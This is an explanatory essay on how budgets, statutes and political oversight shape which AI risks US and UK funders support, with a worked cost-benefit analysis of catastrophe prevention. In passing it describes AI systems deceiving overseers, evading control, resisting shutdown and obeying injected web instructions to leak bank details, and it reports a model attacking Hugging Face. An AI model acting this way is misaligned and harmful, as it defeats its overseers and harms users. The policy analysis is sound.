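# How political accountability shapes which AI risks public research money can target

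## How public research money is approved, and what its funders call AI risk

Governments fund a large part of university research on artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the main funder is the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that gives grants but does no research itself. *The National Science Foundation* (Harris, 2021), an overview from Congress's research service, ranked the agency as the top federal source of money for basic research in computer science and mathematics. Some of that money supports research on how AI systems fail or cause harm. Part of this research may bear on the worst cases, such as AI that helps someone kill very large numbers of people, or AI that people can no longer control.

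NSF officials spend taxpayers' money, so they have to defend their choices to the President's budget office, members of Congress, auditors, reporters and, indirectly, voters. Harris traced the tension between scientific independence and public accountability to the agency's founding in 1950. The effect of this tension on AI research is hard to see from outside, because an official or scientist who expects criticism can change the description of a project, the project itself, or neither, and the public record may look much the same in each case.

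### One grant, from statute to audit

A hypothetical university team wants $600,000 over three years for interpretability, which is research into why an AI model behaves as it does, including by examining its internal workings. The team hopes to learn whether a language model's internal activity differs when the model gives a false answer to a question it normally gets right. Many people can stop or change this project before the team hires anyone.

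In the US Congress, an authorisation law permits a programme and a separate appropriation law funds it. The science committees write the authorising bills, and a member who dislikes a field of research can try to strike the programme, narrow its purpose or order the National Science Foundation (NSF) to study something else. Congress can authorise far more than it appropriates. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, counted four times in about twenty years that Congress authorised a doubling of NSF's budget but did not fund it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised roughly $81 billion for NSF over five years, an average of about $16 billion a year. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. Widder, a long-time advocate for the agency, argues that the duties in these laws bind NSF whether or not the money comes, so each one reduces the amount that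 officials can allocate at their discretion.

The next step is the President's budget request. NSF drafts its part, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, decides what goes to Congress. OMB can shrink or delete a programme at this stage, before any legislator has seen it. The National Science Board, whose 24 outside members govern NSF jointly with its director, is supposed to approve the draft first. The White House fired the whole Board in April 2026, and Widder found the seats still empty that September.

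The request is not binding, and in January 2026, by Widder's account, the appropriations committees rejected a proposed 57 percent cut to NSF. Appropriators can raise or lower a sum, and they can forbid spending on a named purpose. The American Educational Research Association's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* lists a ban on funds for diversity, equity and inclusion among that year's proposals. Appropriators can also write instructions into the report that accompanies a bill, usually with the words "The Committee expects". The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) has an example addressed to the White House science office. Report language generally lacks the force of law, but an agency head who ignores it has to go back to the same committee for funding the following year.

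Even then, the President may try not to spend the money. The law firm Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains that the President can ask Congress to cancel a sum and withhold it for 45 days of session while Congress decides. If the request arrives days before the fiscal year ends, the money can expire before Congress acts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, concluded in autumn 2026 that the President may not let money expire this way. The administration disagrees, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the practice, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). At NSF, the administration simply declined to spend $234 million that Congress had allocated for research equipment and construction in fiscal 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics budget tracker *FY2026 National Science Foundation*.

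Once NSF has its funding, its staff write a solicitation, a public document that describes which proposals the agency wants and which are out of scope. An exclusion at this stage can rule out a whole line of work without anyone rejecting a proposal. Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), which President Trump signed in August 2025, requires a senior political appointee, or someone the appointee designates, to approve each solicitation. It also requires awards to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable.

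The team's proposal then goes to merit review. NSF described the procedure in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a solicitation that excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Usually three to ten outside experts judge a proposal on its potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and to benefit society ("broader impacts"). An NSF programme officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, and a division director acts on it, but no money is committed until a grants officer signs. Poor ratings can lead to rejection, and a programme officer can recommend against a proposal that reviewers liked. Small objections matter because most proposals are rejected; Harris put the success rate at 28 percent in fiscal 2020.

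Executive Order 14332 adds an appointee here too, who must discuss applications with the panel or programme staff before awards go out and must not "routinely defer" to peer reviewers. In May 2026 OMB proposed adding similar powers to the general rules for federal grants. Congress blocked that proposal until 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law. In November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had dropped its plan to follow the proposal. The executive order is separate from the blocked rule.

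If the team wins, NSF publishes an award abstract, a public summary of the grant. A typical abstract, such as the one for *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, ends with a standard statement that the award reflects NSF's statutory mission and passed review on both criteria. Few people outside the field will read anything else about the grant. A reporter or legislator's aide who dislikes the abstract can't veto the grant, but can publicise the abstract, write to the agency or raise it at a hearing. Government officials can go further, because the 2025 order directs agencies to include grant terms that let them end an award "for convenience", including when it no longer advances agency priorities.

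The team reports every year. Within 120 days of the grant's end, it must file a final report and a short account for the public, which NSF posts exactly as written. NSF's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can question the team's costs and recommend that NSF recover money, and GAO can examine a whole programme. These auditors mostly check spending and results against what the team promised, so they may judge its work in the third year against a phrase it chose to get through review in the first. Under the 2025 order, an appointee also checks each year whether the grant is consistent with agency priorities, which may have changed since the award.

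### Britain and private foundations

British research money goes through fewer steps, with fewer points at which anyone can intervene in a single grant. The Treasury sets each department's budget for several years at a time in a spending review. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divides its share among funding bodies, chiefly UK Research and Innovation, whose research councils run peer review much as NSF does. Ministers can argue with the Treasury over the total and steer the funding body towards broad priorities, but the Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, leaves the choice between individual proposals to researchers. Members of Parliament approve the budget each year and almost never amend it. Their influence comes afterwards, when the National Audit Office examines the spending and the Public Accounts Committee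 questions the department's top civil servant. That official is personally accountable for value for money and can require a written order from the minister before funding something that looks like poor value. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the department, so fewer layers separate its researchers from ministers.

A private foundation answers to its board and its donors. Tax law requires it to serve charitable purposes and disclose some information, but legislators don't vote on its budget and voters can't remove its trustees. It can therefore name a risk that most people find far-fetched. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) records a $1 million grant to study whether language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves. The entry is a few sentences long and files the grant under "potential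 risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant. A donor who disagreed could stop giving and a board member could object, but everyone else could only complain, so fewer people are in a position to catch a mistake.

### What the risks are

Here, catastrophic risk means the risk of an event that kills or disables people, or destroys or disables institutions, on a very large scale. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential event would be a catastrophe, but a pandemic that killed a hundred million people without ending civilisation would be catastrophic and not existential.

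Both terms describe how bad an outcome is, while misuse and loss of control describe how it comes about. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example in a cyber-attack. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Either can be small. A fraudster using a chatbot is engaged in misuse, and an automated agent that deletes files and resists a shutdown command for an hour is a brief loss of control. A grant on "misuse" may therefore have nothing to do with catastrophe, and researchers funded to study a modest control failure may learn something about a much larger one.

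### What the labels cover

Funders seldom use any of those four terms as the public name of a programme. They prefer an adjective.

"Trustworthy" is the broadest term that funders use in describing AI risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses it in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework for systems that are reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair. Tabassi (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, told a House committee that she led NIST's "trustworthy and responsible" AI programme. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, uses the same adjective in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* for research on overseeing systems with superhuman capabilities, where people cannot directly check whether an answer is correct or safe.

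"Responsible" usually refers to whether people and firms assess a system's effects before release, document the system, and accept blame when it goes wrong.

The word "safe" causes the most confusion, because a grant described only as being for "safe AI" could fund any of several kinds of work. Engineers use the word to mean that a system does not cause harm in operation, and Federal News Network described one NSF programme as an effort to bring the lessons of bridges and aeroplanes to software. In the University of Illinois' *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, the two researchers on a language-model project count false, inconsistent or harmful answers as unsafe operation, such as wrong information that leads to a misdiagnosis. NAIAC, a federal advisory committee, wrote in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) that US leadership on AI safety requires, among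 other things, measuring effects on marginalised communities. Researchers who worry about extinction often use "AI safety" to mean preventing loss of control, above all through alignment, which is research on making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

"Secure" usually means protected against attackers who want to steal, poison or hijack a model. In Washington the word also suggests national security. In May 2025 the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to focus what was then the US AI Safety Institute on the threat from China's AI progress.

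The labels overlap most on robustness, the ability of a system to keep working as intended under unusual conditions or attack. Suppose an AI assistant reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction, obeys it and sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. That is a security failure, because an attacker caused it, and a safety failure, because it harmed someone. The assistant was also untrustworthy, and a regulator might ask whether the firm acted responsibly in releasing it. A laboratory could study the episode under any of these four labels.

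### One project, three descriptions

This section distinguishes between the label, the justification and the content of publicly funded research. The label is the public name a funder gives to a field or programme. The justification is the reason offered for spending the money. The content is what the researchers do, including the models they examine, the failures they look for and the comparisons they run.

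The invented team collects 5,000 factual questions that a language model answers correctly when asked plainly. It then rewrites the prompts to push the model towards false answers, for instance by adding that the user hopes a wrong answer is true. It records the model's internal activity under both sets of prompts, trains a simple classifier to tell the two conditions apart, and tests the classifier on topics absent from its training data. Finally, it alters the model's activity along the direction the classifier found and checks whether this reduces false answers more than a random alteration of the same size does.

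The team describes this work to three audiences.

| Audience | Label | Opening sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Defence committee | Secure AI | "Analysts must know when a model they rely on gives them false information, whether by accident or because an adversary has tampered with it. This project will develop a warning signal." |
| Consumer-protection committee | Trustworthy AI | "People ask chatbots about loans, medicines and contracts. This project will help firms and regulators detect answers that mislead customers." |
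| Foundation worried about extinction | AI safety | "A future system with goals of its own might deceive the people who oversee it. This project tests whether a model's internal activity could reveal the deception." |

The three openings differ in the label, the harm, the victim and the beneficiary, but the questions, recordings, classifier, random comparison and budget are the same. None of the openings is a lie, but each goes further than the evidence, because no experiment in the plan involves a tampered model, a real bank's chatbot or a system that hides its goals.

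Because of that gap, wording can start to change the content of the research, through requests that sound like small adjustments to fit a sponsor. Suppose the defence committee's staff ask for a demonstration that the signal can detect a tampered model. The team would have to build such a model, which would take time from other work. If the consumer committee wanted only questions about loans and medicines, the team would learn less about whether its classifier works on unfamiliar topics.

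Funders justify related research in different ways. NSF announced $9 million for a platform at Northeastern University for examining the internal computations of language models, and presented it as a way to learn how the models operate and what AI will mean for society in the long term. Good Ventures filed its grant for interpretability research at Harvard under risks from advanced AI. The abstract of NSF's *Controlling Generative Models* justifies research on control with the example of a medical chatbot that gives out wrong health information, while NSF's *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* appeals to American leadership, national security and competitiveness. A grant's justification is therefore a poor guide to whether the research bears on catastrophic risk, although these are different projects and cannot show that any one team altered its plans to suit a funder.

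Political accountability may change how publicly funded AI research is described, the research itself, or both. Comparing solicitations, abstracts and press releases from before and after a political shift can largely show whether the wording changed. Finding out whether the research changed requires evidence about methods, about which models and failures researchers test, and about proposals that funders declined or that nobody wrote. Evidence about these proposals is the hardest to find and may matter most, because a funder can move a whole field away from catastrophic risk through its choice of projects, even if every team it supports runs the experiments it always planned.

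## How statutes and budgets fix the wording of research programmes

An NSF programme officer drafting a solicitation has good reason to take its main terms from a law, an executive order or a presidential plan, because the borrowed wording is evidence that Congress permits the spending and that somebody in power wants it.

Legal permission is the easier part of funding AI risk research at NSF. A federal law called the purpose statute requires agencies to spend each appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. But Congress gives NSF most of its research money as a lump sum for carrying out the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, which covers basic research in nearly every science. So an NSF officer could lawfully fund a study of how AI systems might escape human control without citing any law about AI.

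Programme officers find it harder to show that someone wants the work now that a political appointee must approve each solicitation. An officer who copies a phrase from the President's plan answers the appointee's likely question in advance, and has a reply ready if a legislator's aide later asks why taxpayers paid for the project.

Officials rarely record why they chose a word, so this account infers their motives mostly from their incentives. It is easy to see, though, that people asking for money borrow the administration's language. In April 2026, House members sought fiscal 2027 funds for NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Their letter, ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), tied the request to American competitiveness "through the AI Action Plan and other Administration priorities". They cited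 the President's plan to support their request even though Congress controls the money.

### "Trustworthy" since 2020

Congress used "trustworthy" as its standard adjective for AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of an annual defence law. One purpose of the initiative was to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress directed NSF to support research areas that would "contribute to the development and deployment" of such systems, and NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing their risks.

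Congress did not define "trustworthiness" but asked NIST to "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of" it. The clause lists twelve aspects, including safety, security, robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability, and then adds "other properties". An officer could cite it for both a study of biased hiring software and a study of language models that deceive their users.

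The word "trustworthy" had support in both parties. In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order on the use of "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, kept the word and added "safe" and "secure". It directed NIST to produce guidelines for "developing and deploying safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems".

Biden's order also went further than Congress had. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could do serious harm. Its three examples of such harm were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example describes loss of control without using the term. The definition determined which companies had to report to the government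 and guided NIST's work on testing. An NSF officer who wanted to support research on deceptive models could also have quoted it, although it did not direct NSF to fund anything.

That option ended after less than fifteen months, when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the legal basis for the phrase about evading human control. "Trustworthy" kept its legal basis because the 2020 Act stayed in force, and repealing it would take a vote of both chambers.

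Republicans still use the older word "trustworthy". When the House Science Committee approved a set of AI bills in June 2026, it promised "secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI technologies" in its summary of one bill. Another would direct NSF to support fellowships for people who build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backed a shared computing resource because he said researchers need it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

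### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, proposes a technology development programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (p. 9). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the military, would lead it with CAISI and NSF.

The drafters justified the work by arguing that language models are unpredictable. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on the model in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. A safety researcher worried about extinction could accept that argument and still think it left out the main reason for the work.

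The sentence was a recommendation, listed under "Recommended Policy Actions" and without funding. But the heads of all three agencies serve under the President, so a recommendation in his plan is close to an order for them. It was also a better citation for an NSF officer than the 2020 Act, because it named the agency and the subject together and came from the administration then in office.

The wording is narrower than the 2020 Act's in one way, because fairness and privacy have no obvious place in it. It still leaves open which risks to study, because its three subjects are areas of technical work rather than harms. "AI control systems" is especially open to interpretation. Some safety researchers use "control" for safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them, such as having a second model inspect the first one's code before anyone runs it. A defence engineer might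 take the same phrase to mean the equipment an operator uses to direct a drone. Programme managers can choose either reading because the drafters did not specify one.

### What H.R. 9363 would require

Executive branch officials created CAISI, and a later administration could close it in the same way. Obernolte wants to establish it in law. In January 2026 he argued that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. His AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, followed on 18 June. It would amend the 2020 Act and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

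A 2024 House bill had a similar aim and a nearly identical official title. CongressDocket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) gives the aim in that title as American leadership in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety of artificial intelligence systems". The title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) omits the three qualities and gives the aim as leadership in evaluating "artificial intelligence systems". The new bill's drafters seem to have worked from the old text, because its main section still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability".

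The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) sets out the centre's duties most fully. The committee adopted this replacement text, dated 22 June, with further changes. It would require the centre's director to improve the security of certain AI systems and "seek to reduce any risk of misuse", and it lists seven threats.

| Threat in the bill | What it usually means |
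|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when a user loads the file |
| Model tampering | Someone alters a model so that it behaves differently |
| Data leakage | A model or its operator exposes private data |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Someone plants instructions in material that a model will read |
| Model extraction | Someone copies a model's abilities, often by sending it many queries |
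| Model jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards |
| Supply chain attack | Someone corrupts a component that a developer obtains from elsewhere |

The director would also arrange voluntary tests of AI systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The director would work on guidelines for "security and reliability", including robustness and interpretability, and compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries.

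The list therefore covers some catastrophic risk, from weapons and large cyber-attacks, and treats it mainly as misuse. The substitute text does not mention loss of control. It also does not contain the words "safety" or "trustworthy", although the committee used "trustworthy" in its summary of the bill.

On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, after adding three relevant amendments by voice vote. Bill Foster's amendment concerns standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Valerie Foushee's adds research on interpretability and explainability. George Whitesides's instructs CAISI to assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development". Whitesides's amendment comes closest to addressing loss of control, because people may struggle to check systems that improve other AI systems with little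 human involvement. The committee did not use the phrase "loss of control" when describing any of the three amendments.

Suitable wording was available on the day Obernolte introduced his bill. Another House member's draft amendment, then on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), described AI that could substantially reduce people's ability to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain" or disable it.

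It is not on record why Obernolte's drafters left out such language, but the division of work between committees may be part of the reason. The bill began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Its drafters split it so that each committee received the parts within its jurisdiction (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on severe risks from the most capable models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and the research centre went to the Science Committee.

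The wish for a unanimous vote may have mattered too, since a sponsor who wants every vote has a reason to leave out a disputed phrase, whatever he thinks of the risk. At the same meeting, Representative Luz Rivas complained that the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on nearby communities. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would take up an idea automatically, Roll Call reported.

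Obernolte himself evidently believes that loss of control is part of CAISI's mission. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing that week, Obernolte told the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A future director could quote the sponsor's remark to defend research on loss of control, but it would carry far less weight than a line in the law.

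The bill has not become law. AIP's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), records nothing after the committee vote in June. In September Obernolte hoped to combine several AI bills for a House vote in December, and in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that has not cleared both chambers by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a new version of the bill could name different risks.

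### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* reported that the joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators tell agencies how to divide their money, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI. CAISI could receive up to $10 million.

"No less than" sets a minimum for funding NIST's AI work as a whole, while "up to" sets only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST could have complied by giving the centre very little. CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. That is about 0.5% of NIST's budget.

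H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the duties in his own bill and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Babin also favoured an increase but did not want the number to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment, and in July Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources. The bill left committee at $20 million. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and NSF's experience with its promised doublings is a reason to doubt that they would.

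These sums affect which research a director can choose. If one technical employee costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for about 33 people, $20 million for 66 and $100 million for 333, provided none of the money goes on computing time. A director with 33 staff who had to cover seven named security threats, weapons tests and comparisons with China would have few people left for a risk that the law does not mention. A director with 333 could set up a loss-of-control team without neglecting any of the named duties.

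### Instructions for fiscal 2027

Appropriators can give agencies very specific instructions. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) quotes one, unrelated to AI, from the fiscal 2027 instructions to NSF that accompany the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The committee directed NSF to stop implementing new policies on public access to research until the White House science office had repealed an August 2022 memo, and to report back within 30 days of the bill becoming law.

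The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is much less specific about AI. It endorses work at NSF, NIST and the federal weather and oceans agency "to enhance American competitiveness" through research in quantum information science, AI, weather and climate, and other strategic fields. An officer could copy that sentence to justify a programme, but it names no particular risk to study. Teams studying model deception and teams making chatbots cheaper to run could both present their projects as contributions to competitiveness.

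None of this was final in early December 2026. The Senate bill was a draft for committee use, dated 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and the two chambers had not agreed on a common text. Appropriators could still add or drop a detailed instruction on AI risk in the final negotiations.

### How far the wording limits the research

The hypothetical interpretability team from the previous section, which planned to look inside a language model for signs that an answer is false, could run the same experiment under the 2020 Act, the Action Plan or H.R. 9363. Interpretability is one of the twelve aspects of trustworthiness in the Act, one of the three subjects in the Action Plan, and an example under "security and reliability" in H.R. 9363. The team would lose only the chance to quote a passage about AI systems that deceive their overseers. This example suggests that a list does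 not always restrict officials' choice of risks more than broad terms do.

Suppose the team also wants to train a model to conceal a goal, to test whether its classifier detects the concealment. The team could have cited the mention of the evasion of human control in Biden's order. Under the Action Plan, it would depend on the programme manager reading "control systems" as safety researchers do. Under H.R. 9363, it would probably have to rely on a catch-all that lets the director take "any other action" needed for the centre's general work, which includes measuring risks from AI.

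Besides that catch-all, the bill would let the director examine "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and have the main say in defining which systems the law covers. An annual report to Congress would have to assess new capabilities that might affect national security, including those that AI systems could plausibly acquire in the coming years. An AI system's ability to evade its operators would easily fit that description. So the bill's list does not legally prevent CAISI from studying loss of control, even though it omits the phrase.

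The list would still influence what gets done first, because a director with a small staff will prioritise the items that somebody is going to check. Congress could ask why there are no guidelines on prompt injection, which the law would require the centre to work on, but nobody could make the same complaint about a missing study of loss of control. The annual report would add to this pressure, since the Secretary of Commerce would have to send two committees the centre's budget, goals and measures of progress, and a comparison of American and foreign AI.

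A longer list of statutory functions makes the problem worse. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would give CAISI seventeen functions. They include safeguards against weapons development and cyber-attacks, as well as watermarking, fraud, semiconductor supply chains and a list of occupations that need more training. Loss of control is not among them. Because the functions "include" these seventeen, the centre could in principle take on others, but it is hard to see how it would get through even the seventeen on $10 million a year.

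One weakness of broad wording is that it gives discretion to whoever has the final say over a programme. When that was a career officer interested in catastrophic risk, "trustworthy" could cover research on it. Under the 2025 executive order on grants, a political appointee has the final say, and one who thinks loss of control is science fiction can read "trustworthy" to exclude it without breaking any law. A statute that named the risk would give the career officer grounds to object. It would also oblige a later officer to keep spending on that risk even if the evidence for it had weakened, so scientists have a fair reason to be wary of such lists.

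The evidence is stronger for the 2020 Act than for H.R. 9363. The Act has been in force for almost six years, under three presidential terms, and its main adjective has been applied to very different priorities. H.R. 9363 has never been in force, so the claim that its list would crowd out other work is a prediction based on budgets and incentives. If the bill passed and the centre received $20 million, the claim could be tested more fairly by counting how many staff work on anything the list leaves out.

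## Whether spending on catastrophic risk can be justified to taxpayers

A programme officer can cite a statute or a presidential plan to show that the government permits research on catastrophic AI risk. Taxpayers may still ask why their money should be spent on preventing a disaster that has never happened, when it could pay for roads or cancer treatment. Governments often answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a dollar value on a policy's effects and compare that value with the policy's cost.

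In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that this ordinary method already supports far more spending on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if officials count only people alive today. The 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which funds this kind of research and recommended the Harvard interpretability grant.

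### Why they leave out future generations

A better-known argument for preventing catastrophes comes from longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. They point out that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living, and many conclude that this would be an overwhelming moral loss.

Shulman and Thornley think the premise that losing all future people would be overwhelmingly bad is a poor basis for policy in a democracy, partly because many voters reject it. They also think it "overshoots", because it implies that a government should accept huge sacrifices today to reduce the risk of that loss even slightly. The government might pay scientists large salaries to leave any field that adds slightly to the danger, or build underground colonies whose residents never rejoin the rest of the world. To pay for this, it would have to raise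 taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security and medical care. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. At $5 a year per American, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they would spend on goods such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. They are hopeful about persuading people, and cite a survey in which the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. But that answer cost the respondents nothing,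 so it is weak evidence that they would accept a tax.

Cost-benefit analysis also has the advantage of familiarity in Washington, where executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. But Congress does not need such an analysis to set a research budget, so its members can ignore a favourable result.

### The value of a small reduction in risk

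The calculation depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. It is not the price of any particular person's life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

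The formula is:

benefit = population at risk × reduction in each person's probability of death × value of a statistical life

Take 330 million Americans, a value of $10 million per statistical life, and a programme that cuts the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a million:

330,000,000 × 0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 billion

Reducing the risk by one in a million in absolute terms, for example from ten in a million to nine in a million, is worth $10 per American. A programme with a budget of $10 million, the amount CAISI received for fiscal 2026, costs each American about three cents. It breaks even if it reduces the risk by about three in a billion.

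The example assumes that everyone faces the same risk, that people would pay a thousandth as much to remove a thousandth of the risk, that the programme does not make some other disaster more likely, and that the benefit arrives at once. If the benefit came ten years later and officials discounted it at 7 percent a year, it would fall to about $1.7 billion, and the programme would need to cut the risk by about six in a billion. The method works only for small changes in risk. Multiplying 330 million people by $10 million gives $3.3 quadrillion, which is far more than Americans own, so they could not pay that much to avoid certain death.

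Even if these points made the result ten times less favourable, the programme would need to reduce the risk by only about 30 in a billion. It is harder to establish whether the programme reduces the risk at all.

### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to a much larger programme. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. They combine these, spread the risk evenly over time, and get a chance of about 1 percent that an American alive today will die in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

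In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They claim that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. To be cautious, they use the bottom of the US Transportation Department's range for the value of a statistical life and a high discount rate.

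| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, so 5/9 of 0.1 points) | about 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, among 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per statistical life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year | $646 billion |
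| Share that goes to Americans alive today, about 80 percent | $517 billion |

The package passes by a modest margin on these cautious figures. It would fail if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, or about 0.08 if officials counted only Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, the department's main value and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The AI part passes more easily because it costs less. On the cautious figures, $10 billion would need to cut the risk by only about 1.5 in 100,000.

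### Whether anyone can demonstrate the reduction

No experiment could detect a change of three in a billion in the risk of an event that has never occurred, so an advocate of the spending has to estimate the change by multiplying guesses about a chain of events.

The hypothetical team has a $600,000 grant to look for signs of false answers inside a language model. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an AI system that deceives its overseers will kill everyone in the country. Suppose also that the grant has a 1-in-100 chance of producing a reliable warning signal, that developers have a 1-in-10 chance of using it, that the signal then has a 1-in-10 chance of preventing the disaster, and that there is a 1-in-100 chance that nobody else would have found the method in time. Multiplying these chances gives a one-in-a-billion reduction in the probability of the disaster, worth $3.3 million,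 or more than five times the cost of the grant. If the first and last guesses are each ten times too high, the benefit falls to $33,000, far less than the grant costs.

Reviewers could get some evidence about the middle of this chain, because the team can test its signal and developers can report whether they use it. But reviewers would have almost no evidence for the first number. Lawmakers who call this research speculative therefore have a point, even if some of them would say the same about any figure.

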